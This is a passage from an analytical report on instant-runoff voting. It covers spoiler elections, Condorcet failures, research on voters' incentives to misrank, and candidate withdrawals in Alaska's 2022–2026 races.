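| Worlobah | Gordon | Arab | 1,299 |
| Worlobah | – | – | 492 |

Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, which makes Arab the spoiler.

But Arab has the best claim to the seat on most other measures. Arab had the most first choices. Each candidate lost one head-to-head contest, but Arab lost by only 19 votes, compared with 73 for Worlobah and 225 for Gordon. All five points-based rules that Fox and Bruyns tested elect Arab. When McCune and Wilson added first and second choices together, Worlobah came last. Although the removal test identifies a spoiler here, it would be odd to conclude that Gordon should have won.

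The 908 voters who ranked Arab, then Gordon, then Worlobah also got their last choice. They could have done better if some of them had put Gordon first. If between 80 and 112 had switched, Worlobah would have been eliminated and Arab, their favourite, would have beaten Gordon. If 113 or more had switched, Gordon would have won.

Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, and five were running. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* says the cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five.

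### Later cases and larger collections

The 182 elections include none from Oakland after 2020, so the District 4 school board race of November 2022 is not among them. The head-to-head contests in that race also formed a cycle, even though voters could rank every candidate. Without Nick Resnick, Pecolia Manigo would have beaten the winner, Mike Hutchinson, making the race the fourth documented single-seat American election with a spoiler.

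Fox and Bruyns studied 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023, including those that a candidate won outright. All but two, Ward 2 and Oakland, had a Condorcet winner. The collection includes all four known spoiled elections, which make up about 1 per cent of the total and about 2 per cent of the 193 elections without a first-round majority.

McCune and Wilson's 2026 collection is larger still, with 401 American, 325 Australian and 1,128 Scottish contests. The American contests include 27 votes held by the American Psychological Association, and the Australian ones are mostly local elections in New South Wales. Most contests in the collection had more than three candidates, so McCune and Wilson ran each count until three remained and then checked whether IRV had elected the weakest of the three, judged by total points or by first and second choices combined.

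With the ballots as cast, this happened in two American contests (Ward 2 and a 2021 council election in Moab, Utah) and two Australian ones (the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill and a 2015 state assembly race in Lismore). McCune and Wilson interpret Moab and Hunters Hill as centre squeezes because each had a Condorcet winner whom IRV did not elect. Moab's election filled more than one seat, so it differs somewhat from Alaska's and Burlington's. In Lismore, IRV did elect the Condorcet winner, who was the weakest under only one way of scoring short ballots.

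Four in 726 is lower than the earlier rates, but it counts weak winners rather than squeezes. It excludes Burlington and Alaska because Kiss and Peltola each outscored the spoiler. A search for weak winners finds some squeezes by accident and misses others, so these totals can't replace the rates from the 182 elections.

The result also depends on how short ballots are treated. McCune and Wilson filled in the missing choices of voters who ranked only one candidate, in proportion to how that candidate's other supporters had ranked the rest. The number of American contests in which the winner had the fewest first and second choices combined then rose from two to nine. Nobody knows whether those voters had such preferences, but if they did, IRV elects weak candidates more often than the recorded ballots show.

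The Scottish figures need the most caution. According to Brubach and colleagues, only 58 of the 1,128 contests filled a single seat, and most of the others filled three or four. Parties in those wards often put up several candidates, so the last three left under IRV may be two from one party and one from another. McCune and Wilson also made a version of the data with one candidate per party, which reduced the number of contests won by the candidate with the fewest first and second choices from 26 to 16. Even in that version, the ballots come from voters who were choosing a group of councillors.

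Brubach and colleagues found spoilers in 49 of the 999 multi-seat contests, or 4.9 per cent, under the rules Scotland actually uses. This is higher than the American rate, but spoilers can arise in more ways in a multi-seat count, because removing a candidate can also change the number of votes needed for a seat and how surplus votes transfer.

None of these papers identifies a spoiled single-seat American election held after November 2022. The candidates accused of spoiling Alaska's House and Senate races in November 2026 were not spoilers on the removal test. However, Fox and Bruyns's data end in 2023, and the lack of later cases in published searches is weak evidence that there have been none.

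### Which elections should count

Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that these failures are of little practical concern, and note that the rates would be even lower if they had included elections won in the first round. Of Fox and Bruyns's 421 elections, 228 were won in the first round, so including them more than halves any rate.

Critics of IRV prefer to calculate its failure rate over a smaller set of elections. Advocates of a rival system, score runoff voting, cited a study as showing that IRV misses the Condorcet winner about 20 per cent of the time. The think tank Sightline replied that this figure applied only to close elections in which three candidates each have about a third of the vote, and that the real-world rate is under 1 per cent because such elections are rare.

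Both figures can be right because they measure different things. For a city deciding whether to adopt IRV, the relevant figure is the rate across all its likely elections, including the many where IRV prevents a minor candidate from being a spoiler, as they would have been under plurality. But a voter choosing between two similar candidates, with a strong opponent on the other side, already knows that this is one of the risky elections, so the overall rate understates the risk that voter faces.

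The last three candidates in all four spoiled elections were fairly close. The table shows their percentages of the vote once the others had gone, along with two other elections from the list of eight:

| Election | Leader | Second | Third | Spoiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska, August 2022 | Peltola 40.2 | Palin 31.3 | Begich 28.5 | Palin |
| Burlington, 2009 | Wright 37.3 | Kiss 33.8 | Montroll 28.9 | Wright |
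| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Arab 36.3 | Worlobah 32.3 | Gordon 31.4 | Arab |
| Oakland District 4, 2022 | Resnick 37.9 | Hutchinson 31.1 | Manigo 31.0 | Resnick |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Engardio 38.5 | Melgar 31.8 | Nguyen 29.6 | None |
| Pierce County, 2008 | Bunney 41.2 | McCarthy 32.0 | Goings 26.9 | None |

In three of the four, the spoiler was the candidate in first place, rather than the usual minor candidate taking a few votes. San Francisco and Pierce County show that a close three-way race doesn't always produce a spoiler. The table can't show how often it does, because all six elections were chosen for some failure.

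According to *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023), earlier work on three-candidate races counts an election as close if all three candidates have more than 25 per cent of first choices. That threshold makes sense for upward failures, in which the winner loses by gaining votes, because they can't happen below it. The runner-up must fall behind the candidate who had been last and be eliminated instead. The candidate who had been last then inherits fewer ballots than they already hold, so they reach the final with less than twice their own first choices. The original winner has all the other first choices, which is more than the total minus twice the last-placed candidate's share. The last-placed candidate can therefore win only with more than a quarter of first choices.

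A squeeze has no such minimum, and in a polarised electorate it can eliminate a Condorcet winner who has far fewer first choices than that. A count limited to races where all three candidates won more than 25 per cent of first choices would miss these failures, though none of the four American cases is of this kind.

### What simulations suggest

Few real elections are close in this way, so researchers have estimated the risk by simulating them. In *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, Ornstein and Norman (2014) estimated that upward failure occurs in at least 15 per cent of competitive three-candidate elections, and advised reformers to be wary of IRV. Their model places voters on two issues, with three candidates who adapt their positions. In *Comments on Ornstein and Norman*, the political scientist Jack Nagel (2013) noted that the simulated rate depends heavily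 on where the voters stand, ranging from 0.7 to 51 per cent across the model's four distributions of voters.

Miller (2017), in *Closeness matters*, derived the exact conditions for monotonicity failure with three candidates and found that the problem becomes very substantial when the race among all three is close. This agrees with Ornstein and Norman about close races but does not imply that failures are common in elections generally.

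The 15 per cent figure is closer to the American record than it looks. Graham-Squire and McCune found three upward failures in 182 elections. If 15 per cent of close races have one, three failures would be expected from 20 close races, or about one in nine of the elections. Twenty is a believable number, though the comparison can't be made directly because they give rates only for the whole database. For the observed rate to match the highest simulated ones, there would have to be far fewer close races.

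*Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* provides some direct evidence that monotonicity failures are more common in close contests. It searches 1,049 multi-seat contests for a round in which three remaining candidates, including an eventual winner and an eventual loser, have similar vote totals. The share of these close contests with a monotonicity failure rises as the smallest of the three totals is required to be nearer the largest.

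Simulations and real elections differ more widely in how often IRV and Condorcet rules pick different winners. The research firm Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* reports a large and consistent advantage for Condorcet rules across more than half a million simulated Senate elections, with voters modelled on a national survey. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real ranked elections, some 2,000 of them political, and finds that the two kinds of rule picked the same winner in the overwhelming majority. The paper's own simulations gave Condorcet rules only a slight edge.

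The difference is probably due in part to who runs. A simulation can put three viable candidates in every race, but in real elections parties and donors discourage some viable candidates from running, and many who do run have little support. Real elections are therefore the better guide to how often IRV has gone wrong so far.

Past elections may be a worse guide to the future if IRV encourages strong third candidates, which is one of the reasons people support it. Burlington already had three competitive parties, and one of its two elections among the 182 in the database was spoiled.

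## How strong the incentive to misrank is

In the four spoiled American elections, some group of voters could have gained by misranking, but most of them could not have known it when they voted. Before an election, a voter has to weigh what a dishonest ranking might gain against how unlikely it is to matter. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki estimated the result of that tradeoff for about 220,000 people.

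### The gain for one voter

Eggers and Nowacki used people's preferences from 160 election surveys to compare the incentive to vote dishonestly under plurality and IRV. For each person under each system, they found the ballot with the best expected result, given how the others were likely to vote, and measured how much better it was than an honest ballot. They then averaged these gains for each system, counting zero for anyone whose best ballot was the honest one.

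Eggers and Nowacki assumed that voters could not predict the result exactly, and varied how precise the predictions were and how many other voters were strategic. They report on the JOP Blog that the average gain was about five times larger under plurality than under IRV when predictions were fairly precise and few others were strategic. The gap grew when predictions were vaguer or more people voted strategically.

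However, they also found that when predictions were precise and everyone else voted honestly, a larger share of voters could gain from misranking under IRV than under plurality. In some electorates, the share was much larger.

The two findings are consistent because the average gain depends on both how many voters can gain and how much each gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 voters in 100 could gain 10 points each under plurality, and 40 in 100 could gain 1.5 points each under IRV. The average gain across all 100 voters would be 3 points under plurality, five times the 0.6 points under IRV, even though fewer voters could gain under plurality.

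Misranking gains a voter little under IRV because an honest ballot usually transfers to the compromise candidate once the favourite is eliminated. It helps only if it changes who reaches the final, and even then it only improves the odds there. For the Palin voter who valued Begich at 0.6, sending Begich to the final instead of Palin raised the expected result from 0.40 to 0.53, a gain of 0.13. Under plurality, a vote that elected Begich instead of Peltola would gain that voter 0.6. Swapping two names on a ranked ballot moves the gap between them by two votes, which doubles the IRV gain to 0.26, still less than half the plurality gain.

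When some voters compromise under IRV, they tend to remove the reason for others to do so. If enough of Palin's voters had ranked Begich first to put him in the final, the rest would have had no need to join them. This is probably why, in Eggers and Nowacki's results, opportunities to gain by misranking under IRV tended to disappear when more of the other voters were strategic. Under plurality, by contrast, each supporter who abandons a third candidate makes that candidate look more hopeless to those who remain.

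An average over 160 electorates is a poor guide to any particular race, though. Palin's voters in August 2022 had far more to gain from misranking than the average voter.

### Groups of voters

One ballot almost never decides a large election, so most comparisons of voting rules are based on whether a group could have changed the result. An election is open to coalitional manipulation if some voters could change their ballots and elect a candidate they all prefer to the honest winner. Alaska's special election qualifies, because 2,582 Palin voters could have done this. So does any election in which every voter ranks all the candidates and the Condorcet winner loses. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the person elected, and those voters could change the result by ranking the Condorcet winner first.

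Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules this way on simulated three-candidate elections. They drew the voters' preferences from six sources, two of them opinion surveys, and recorded how often no group of voters could gain by misranking. Only rules that let a single ballot settle the election were more resistant than IRV and a hybrid that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses IRV. The results were much the same for all six sources. Green-Armytage (2011), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, had already found IRV the least vulnerable of eight rules.

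Because the hybrid did so well, IRV's resistance to strategic voting can't come from passing over Condorcet winners. Part of it comes from ignoring a voter's lower rankings until their higher choices are eliminated. Under the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on a ballot, voters can lower a strong rival's score by ranking that rival last. Under IRV this does nothing while the voters' favourite is still in the count. A group has to change the order of elimination instead, which it can't do in most elections.

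### Why some winners can't be displaced

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, found a condition under which every such group must fail. A candidate *c* is a super Condorcet winner if, for every set *K* of candidates containing *c*,

s(*c*, P_K) > w(P) / |K|.

Here P_K means the ballots with every candidate outside *K* struck off, and s(*c*, P_K) is the number of those ballots that then have *c* on top. On the right, w(P) is the total number of ballots and |K| is the number of candidates in the set. In other words, *c* must have more than an average share of the votes in every possible field. (The set must include at least one rival, as Durand and two co-authors later specified, since no candidate can get more votes than there are ballots.)

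When the set has two members, the condition means that *c* beats the other candidate head to head, so every super Condorcet winner is also a Condorcet winner. In a three-candidate race, the only other requirement is that *c* have more than a third of the first choices.

Suppose Centre has 36 of 100 first choices, Left has 34 and Right has 30, and Centre would beat either rival head to head. For Left to win, its supporters would have to get Centre eliminated before the final. Centre's 36 voters will not help, because they prefer Centre to Left. However the other 64 ballots are divided between Left and Right, one of the two gets 32 or fewer and is eliminated before Centre. If Left survives, it loses the final to Centre, because a majority still prefers Centre.

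The same argument works for any number of candidates. Suppose a group of voters who prefer *d* to *c* misrank to elect *d*. To succeed, they need *c* to come last in some round while *d* is still in the count. Everyone who honestly ranks *c* highest among the remaining candidates prefers *c* to *d*, so those ballots haven't changed. They give *c* more than an average share of the votes, so *c* can't come last.

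Under Morton's rule, a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the votes at any stage wins. This looks similar to Durand's definition but protects less against manipulation, because it covers only the rounds of an honest count. Manipulators can change who is eliminated and so produce different rounds, which is why Durand's definition covers every possible set of remaining candidates.

In Pierce County, McCarthy was the Condorcet winner and won, but she held only 32 per cent of the votes when three candidates remained. She was therefore not a super Condorcet winner, and some of Bunney's voters could have defeated her by switching to Goings.

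Alaska had no super Condorcet winner in August 2022. Only Begich, the Condorcet winner, could have been one, but he had 53,810 first choices and needed 62,861, just over a third of 188,582. A squeezed candidate can never be a super Condorcet winner, because a super Condorcet winner always wins under IRV.

### How much agreement each rule needs

To find out how often such a candidate exists, Durand used a very simple model called Perturbed Culture. Each voter adopts one shared ranking (candidate 1 first, then 2 and so on) with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random, so a higher θ means more concentrated preferences. Each voting rule has a critical value of θ. In large electorates, a group can almost certainly manipulate the result if θ is below that value and almost certainly can't if θ is above it.

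For plurality, the critical value takes a few lines of algebra. With *m* candidates, candidate 1 gets the votes of everyone who adopts the shared ranking and an equal share of the rest, which comes to θ + (1 − θ)/*m* of the total. Half of the random voters prefer some other candidate, say 2, to candidate 1, and if they all vote for 2, that candidate gets (1 − θ)/2. They succeed when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/*m*,

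which simplifies to θ < (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2). With three candidates the critical value is 1/7, so plurality is safe only if more than about 14 per cent of voters share the ranking. With five candidates it is 3/13, or 23 per cent.

For IRV, the critical value is 0 for any number of candidates. In a round with *k* candidates left, candidate 1 has θ + (1 − θ)/*k* of the votes, which is more than 1/*k* whenever θ is above 0. Candidate 1 is therefore a super Condorcet winner in a large enough electorate, even if voters agree only slightly.

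Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, extended the calculation to all the standard ranked rules. These are some of the critical values, rounded:

| Rule | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | Limit with many candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality, then a runoff between the top two | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
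| Maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Borda count | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |

Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Black's rule all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Their thresholds differ because they compare candidates differently when manipulators have created a majority cycle.

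If θ is exactly zero, every ranking is equally likely. In *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) showed that as such an electorate grows, the chance that some group can manipulate an IRV result approaches about 17 per cent with three candidates, 35 per cent with four, 50 per cent with five and 96 per cent with fourteen. Plurality followed by a runoff is identical to IRV with three candidates, but its limit is 100 per cent with four or more. Earlier work had found a limit of 100 per cent for several other major rules, including Borda and plurality. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau also proved that in these electorates IRV is almost always manipulable when there is no super Condorcet winner, so checking for one is a nearly exact test of whether the result can be manipulated.

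### Rates on real ballots

Real voters are less random than that. Durand's 2025 paper used two collections, one based on Netflix ratings and the other on 162 ranked elections in data from FairVote. He made several slightly altered copies of each case and checked all of them:

| | Netflix ratings | FairVote elections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases before copying | 2,243 | 162 |
| Copies checked | 11,215 | 10,044 |
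| Condorcet winner exists | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| Super Condorcet winner exists | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Some group can manipulate IRV | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The rate for Netflix rises with the number of candidates, but Durand found in 2026 that it stayed below 12 per cent with three to eleven candidates. The simple model also predicted the ranking of the other rules fairly well on both collections, although it was wrong about a few, such as the Bucklin rule.

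The 3.7 per cent for FairVote's elections is close to the 3.8 per cent of American elections in which Graham-Squire and McCune found a possible compromise vote, but the agreement owes a little to luck. Durand counted every kind of misranking, not just compromise votes, and 3.7 per cent of 162 elections is only about six, so a few unusual races could change the figure. He also had to complete short ballots at random, which treats people who stop early as having no preference among the remaining candidates. That was probably untrue of Palin's supporters. Researchers at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy agreed that IRV mostly resists undesirable strategic voting, and thought the same of Condorcet rules.

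### What the models assume

Durand's critical value of 0 depends on voters clustering around one shared ranking. If they cluster around two opposed rankings, the result can reverse. Suppose 70 per cent of voters rank three candidates at random, as before, 13.5 per cent rank them Left, Centre, Right, another 13.5 per cent rank them Right, Centre, Left, and the remaining 3 per cent put Centre first. Left and Right each get about 37 per cent of first choices and Centre gets about 26 per cent, so Centre is eliminated first. But Centre would beat either of them head-to-head by 51.5 to 48.5, so the voters who prefer Centre to the eventual winner could elect Centre by ranking it first.

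If the two camps shrink in proportion, Centre still has less than a third of the first choices and still wins both head-to-head contests, by smaller margins. In a large enough electorate, IRV is then almost certain to be manipulable at any level of concentration above zero. Judging by the real ballots, most electorates seem to resemble Durand's model, with one candidate broadly ahead. Alaska's electorate in August 2022 was closer to the two-camp version, with Begich in Centre's place.

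The test also idealises coalitions by assuming that everyone who would gain can agree on a plan, knows the other ballots and carries the plan out exactly. De Panafieu and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic in a large electorate. They suggest reading the rates as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group of honest voters will see the result and wish they had voted differently. That reading fits the 34,049 Alaskans who ranked Palin first and got their last choice.

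The test also gives every opportunity the same weight. San Francisco's failure, which needed an almost exact number of misranked ballots, counts as much as Alaska's, where any number of switchers above the minimum would have worked. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead weight opportunities by the size of the group needed or the risk of backfiring, but they chose a simple count because it requires no further assumptions.

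### What people do in experiments

Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether voters take these opportunities. Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009), in *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, ran 23 sessions in France and Canada with 734 people. Four of the sessions, with 21 people each, included a series of four IRV elections. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20, and each participant had a different position on it. Participants earned 20 euros minus the distance between their position and the winner's.

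The middle candidate, at 10, was the Condorcet winner. With honest voting, this candidate gets three to five of the 21 first choices, depending on how the people at 8 and 12 break their ties. Once the two extreme candidates are out, the moderates at 6 and 14 have eight or nine votes each, so the middle candidate is eliminated next. The middle candidate never won under IRV, but won about half of the elections under plurality and 79 per cent under approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like.

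Participants saw the results after each election and then voted again from the same position. When the candidate at 14 won, someone at position 5 earned 11 euros but would have earned 15 if the candidate at 10 had won. The eight people at positions 0 to 7 could have elected this middle candidate by ranking them first. None of the 16 elections had enough people doing something like this. Blais and colleagues concluded that IRV was too complicated for strategic calculation and that people voted sincerely instead.

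Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, gave voters a much easier problem and got a different result. Their 104 participants in Quebec City and Montreal each voted alongside three computerised voters whose ballots they could see, and their own ballot always mattered. Each person voted 24 times, half under IRV and half under the Borda count, and earned 40, 30, 20 or 10 dollars depending on which candidate won.

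Two of the elections make a neat pair. In both, the participant prefers A to B to C, and C leads with two of the four first choices if the participant votes honestly:

| Computerised ballots | Expected pay, honest ballot | Expected pay, B ranked first | Put B first, then A and C | Voted honestly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCA, CAB, CBA | $22.50 | $25.00 | 39.4% | 18.3% |
| BAC, CAB, CAB | $27.50 | $25.00 | 35.6% | 22.1% |

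In the first row, B is stronger than A against C, so the participant should compromise by ranking B first, much as a Palin voter should have compromised. In the second, A does as well against C as B would, and compromising costs the participant 2.50 dollars. Participants ranked B first almost as often when it lost them money as when it gained them money.

The pattern held across all six elections. Under IRV, participants swapped their top two candidates on 38.5 per cent of first attempts and ranked everyone honestly on 20 per cent. The swap was less common in the three elections where it was a best choice (34 per cent of ballots on average) than in the three where it was a mistake (43 per cent). Only 35.4 per cent of IRV ballots were among the best available, compared with 49.2 per cent of Borda ballots. Participants who cast a best ballot on the first attempt did so again on the second 61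 per cent of the time under IRV and 92 per cent under Borda, which suggests that many IRV participants had found theirs by luck.

The two experiments differ in how honestly participants ranked the candidates, perhaps because of what participants knew. In Dellis and Kröger's experiment, participants could see that their ballot would make a difference, which gave them a reason to look for a ranking that served them better than an honest one. In the earlier experiment, each participant was one of 21 voters and did not see the other ballots. Even so, according to Dellis and Kröger, the published version of that study found that participants reversed one pair of candidates on average. In both experiments, few people under IRV worked out the ballot that served them best.

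Surveys provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In an experiment by Simmons et al. on a US Senate race, ranked-choice voting seemed to reduce both sincere and strategic voting compared with plurality, and left more people unsure how to decide. IVN's *Honest Voters Had a Clear Preference in 2016* (2017) describes a survey in which respondents withheld top support from their honest favourite more often under IRV than under plurality, and suggests confusion as a possible cause. The article is weak evidence by itself, but Dellis and Kröger also saw misplaced swapping.

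If people swap their top two names out of habit, a ballot that ranks Begich first and Palin second may not be sincere, and the cast vote record doesn't show how many of these ballots are. Neither laboratory experiment tested the kind of coordination that could have changed the result in Alaska, with a campaign or party telling thousands of like-minded voters how to rank the candidates. Republicans could have tried this within weeks, when Palin, Begich and Peltola ran against each other again in November.

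## What Alaska's voters and parties did next

Palin, Begich and Peltola ran against each other again on 8 November 2022, this time for a full two-year term, along with Chris Bye, a Libertarian. By then anyone could look up how August's voters had ranked the three main candidates and see that Begich did better than Palin against Peltola. Palin's supporters therefore had good reason to compromise by ranking Begich first.

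| | First choices | Per cent | Change since August | Final round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peltola | 128,553 | 48.8 | +52,754 | 137,263 |
| Palin | 67,866 | 25.7 | +8,893 | 112,471 |
| Begich | 61,513 | 23.3 | +7,703 | – |

Bye and the write-ins shared the other 2 per cent. Officials eliminated Bye and then Begich, and Peltola beat Palin by 55 to 45.

In November, Palin led Begich by 6,353 first choices, a slightly wider gap than in August. Her share of their combined vote was 52.3 per cent in August and 52.5 per cent in November. Some people may have switched in each direction, and many November voters had not voted in August, but there was no net movement towards Begich. If 3,177 of Palin's voters, fewer than one in twenty, had ranked Begich first instead, he would have led her on first choices.

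That would not have won Begich the seat. To overtake Peltola head to head, he needed a net gain of 67,041 votes, about nine in ten of the roughly 73,500 ballots that put Palin, Bye or a write-in first. In August his net gain from Palin's ballots was only about half their number. Peltola was therefore almost certainly the Condorcet winner this time, and Palin was not a spoiler. Peltola's final total was also 52 per cent of all first-round ballots, a majority she did not have in August.

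### What "rank the red" could and couldn't do

Palin had spent the summer telling supporters not to rank. By October she and Begich were both urging voters to "rank the red", meaning to rank every Republican, though they kept attacking each other.

The slogan asks for second choices, which was not what Begich lacked. In August, 34,049 of Palin's voters had already ranked him second, but officials never reached those rankings. The slogan could have elected Palin, though. If the 11,290 voters who ranked only Begich had put her second, she would have beaten Peltola by 97,316 to 91,266.

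The state Republican Party came closer to advising a compromise when it endorsed Begich, because it was asking Republicans to rank him first. Palin's share of the Republican vote didn't fall.

Second choices became more partisan. In August 64 per cent of the Begich ballots that moved to a finalist went to Palin. In November the figure was 84 per cent, counting ballots from Bye and the write-ins as well as Begich's. The campaigns may have contributed to the change. But Begich supporters who preferred Peltola to Palin may have put Peltola first in November, leaving Begich with voters more likely to prefer Palin. Palin would have lost in November by nearly 11,000 votes even if every ballot that dropped out of the count had gone to her.

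### Why Peltola did so much better

Higher turnout is one possible explanation for Peltola's gain in first choices. About 75,000 more people voted in the House race than in August, and she took about three-quarters of the three main candidates' combined gain. Incumbency may also have helped, since she now held the seat and had won it in a race that drew national attention. Some of August's Republican voters may have moved her from second to first, but only 19,119 of them had ranked her second. At least 33,600 of her new first choices must therefore have come from people who had not voted in August or had not ranked her second.

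The totals don't separate new voters from voters who switched candidates, so November is a poor test of how Begich would have done against Peltola in August. It is better evidence about compromise voting. The information was public and only a small number of Palin voters needed to switch to Begich, but there was no visible shift. Most published forecasts had the race leaning Democratic by then, so a Palin voter might have concluded that neither Republican would win. The official August count, unlike the ballot file, also showed only that Palin had come second and Begich third. A Palin supporter who knew only this had good reason to see Begich as the obstacle to beating Peltola.

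### Candidates who withdraw

A candidate can make compromise votes unnecessary by leaving the race. In August 2022, Begich needed 2,582 of Palin's voters to rank him first even though they preferred her. If Palin had withdrawn, everyone who ranked her first and him second could have honestly ranked him first.

Alaska lets candidates withdraw until about nine weeks before the general election, and the next finisher in the primary takes the open place on the ballot. Bye was in the November 2022 race because the Republican Tara Sweeney, who finished fourth in the primary, had withdrawn. He had won 0.6 per cent of the primary vote.

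It is hard to know which candidate should withdraw. The usual answer would be the lower finisher in the primary, but Palin beat Begich in both of the 2022 primaries. Begich would therefore have withdrawn, leaving Palin alone against Peltola, and Peltola would have won, based on the August ballots. A primary in which each voter picks one name measures only first choices, and a squeezed candidate gets few of those. In 2022 Palin and Begich each wanted the other to withdraw, and both stayed in.

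Nancy Dahlstrom, the lieutenant governor, finished third in the 2024 House primary, behind Peltola and Begich. She withdrew a few days later so that Republicans could unite behind Begich, which they had failed to do in 2022. Begich won with 51.31 per cent after the ranked count, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska election results are official* gives his certified margin as 7,876 votes.

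According to Reason, Begich gained around 5,000 votes from the eliminated candidates and Peltola around 4,000, so he must have led by about 7,000 on first choices and would have won under plurality too. Dahlstrom's withdrawal may have decided the election, though. If she had stayed in and been eliminated before the final round, Begich would still have received the votes of her supporters who ranked him next, but not of those who ranked no one after her. If about 7,900 people who would otherwise have chosen him had ranked no one after her, he would have lost the seat. That is fewer than the 11,290 voters who ranked no one after Begich in August 2022, when the electorate was much smaller.

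Reason took the result as further support for the theory that Palin "was simply a bad candidate". The 2024 race was the closest Alaska came to the one-to-one contest between Begich and Peltola implied by the August 2022 ballots. Begich won 51.3 per cent, close to the 52.5 per cent those ballots give him. The match is reassuring, but it proves little because 2024 was a presidential year, Donald Trump carried Alaska with 54.5 per cent, and Peltola had by then been in office for two years.

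### The "silent primary" of 2026

By 2026 withdrawal had become so routine that *After Alaska’s ‘final four’ primary, a silent primary* (Brooks, 2026) described a second contest among candidates for governor over whether to stay in the race. The most important withdrawal was by Tom Begich, a Democrat and Nick's uncle. He came second of 17 candidates in the primary with 34,149 votes, behind Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, another Democrat, who had 36,961. *Tom Begich withdraws his campaign and endorses Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins* (Green, 2026) put their combined share at 43 per cent.

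IRV is supposed to let similar candidates run side by side. Sightline, which supports the Alaska system, wrote that April that people could run "without worrying about splitting votes with similar candidates". But Begich did worry, saying he had seen data suggesting that a single Democrat stood a better chance, as Griffin (2026) reported in *One Democrat to Face Three Republicans for Alaska Governor*. Money was also a factor. His campaign had raised more than $1.3 million and said that continuing would take millions more, according to Bohrer (2026) in *Democrats aim to unite behind one candidate in Alaska governor's race*.

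He was probably more careful than he needed to be. Kreiss-Tomkins won outright in November, and he led the Republican Bernadette Wilson by nearly 15 points in FairVote's unofficial count between the final two candidates. A second Democrat would have made the party lose that final round only if roughly one voter in seven had ranked one Democrat and nobody else. That is a large share, although nobody could have known in August how wide the margin would be.

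The Republicans left three candidates in and relied on rankings. Two of the three, Treg Taylor and Dave Bronson, told voters to rank "1-2-3, not JKT". Huang calls the Republican messages particularly effective because more than 67 per cent of voters who put a Republican first also ranked a second choice. But 71 per cent did so in August 2022, when Palin was telling people not to rank, so the effect is hard to see. In any case, Kreiss-Tomkins had a majority of first choices, so officials never needed the Republican voters' second choices.

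A party can't force a candidate to withdraw. In the 2026 House race, Democrats backed the independent Bill Hill, but Eric Hafner, an imprisoned Democrat, stayed on the ballot with no active campaign, as Winger (2026) noted in *Many Alaska Candidates for Statewide Office Withdraw*. Huang reports that 45 per cent of Hafner's ballots transferred to Hill and 6 per cent to Begich, while almost half transferred to neither.

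### Two Dan Sullivans

The 2026 Senate race had a more suspicious extra candidate, Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., the retired teacher who shared the senator's name. According to Percival, election officials tried to exclude him from the primary, but a state judge overruled them and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision.

The report that people tied to Peltola's campaign had helped recruit the second Sullivan led to state and federal criminal investigations. Prosecutors had charged nobody as of 18 November, according to *Peltola ousts Sullivan in stunning Alaska Senate flip* (Walker, 2026). Peltola has denied knowing of any such scheme. The Justice Department also sued to have certification delayed if the second Sullivan's votes could have changed the outcome. A federal judge dismissed the case two days before the election, finding that the administration had no standing and that its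 proposed remedy was unworkable.

Those votes could not have changed the result. The certified count was 144,486 for Peltola (50.1 per cent), 131,965 for the senator and 4,765 for the teacher (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). Because Peltola had a majority of first choices, officials eliminated nobody.

Peltola narrowly avoided a ranked count in the U.S. Senate race. She was fewer than 300 votes above the majority line in the totals that Hutchinson (2026) published shortly before certification in *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?* But she led the senator by 12,519 votes, and the teacher also named Dan Sullivan, the Republican Gerald Heikes and all the write-ins had only 11,944 between them. Even with every one of those votes, the senator would have lost by 575. He would also have lost under plurality voting, with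 or without the other Sullivan on the ballot.

Hutchinson also worked out where the minor candidates' ballots would have gone in a final round. The last column, which follows from the percentages, is approximate:

| First choice | Ballots | To Peltola | To the senator | To neither | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel J. Sullivan | 4,829 | 34% | 23% | 43% | Peltola, 530 |
| Gerald Heikes | 6,229 | 18% | 41% | 41% | The senator, 1,430 |

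Nobody accused Heikes of anything, but he was keeping more votes from the senator than the senator's namesake was. Eliminating the namesake would have helped Peltola.

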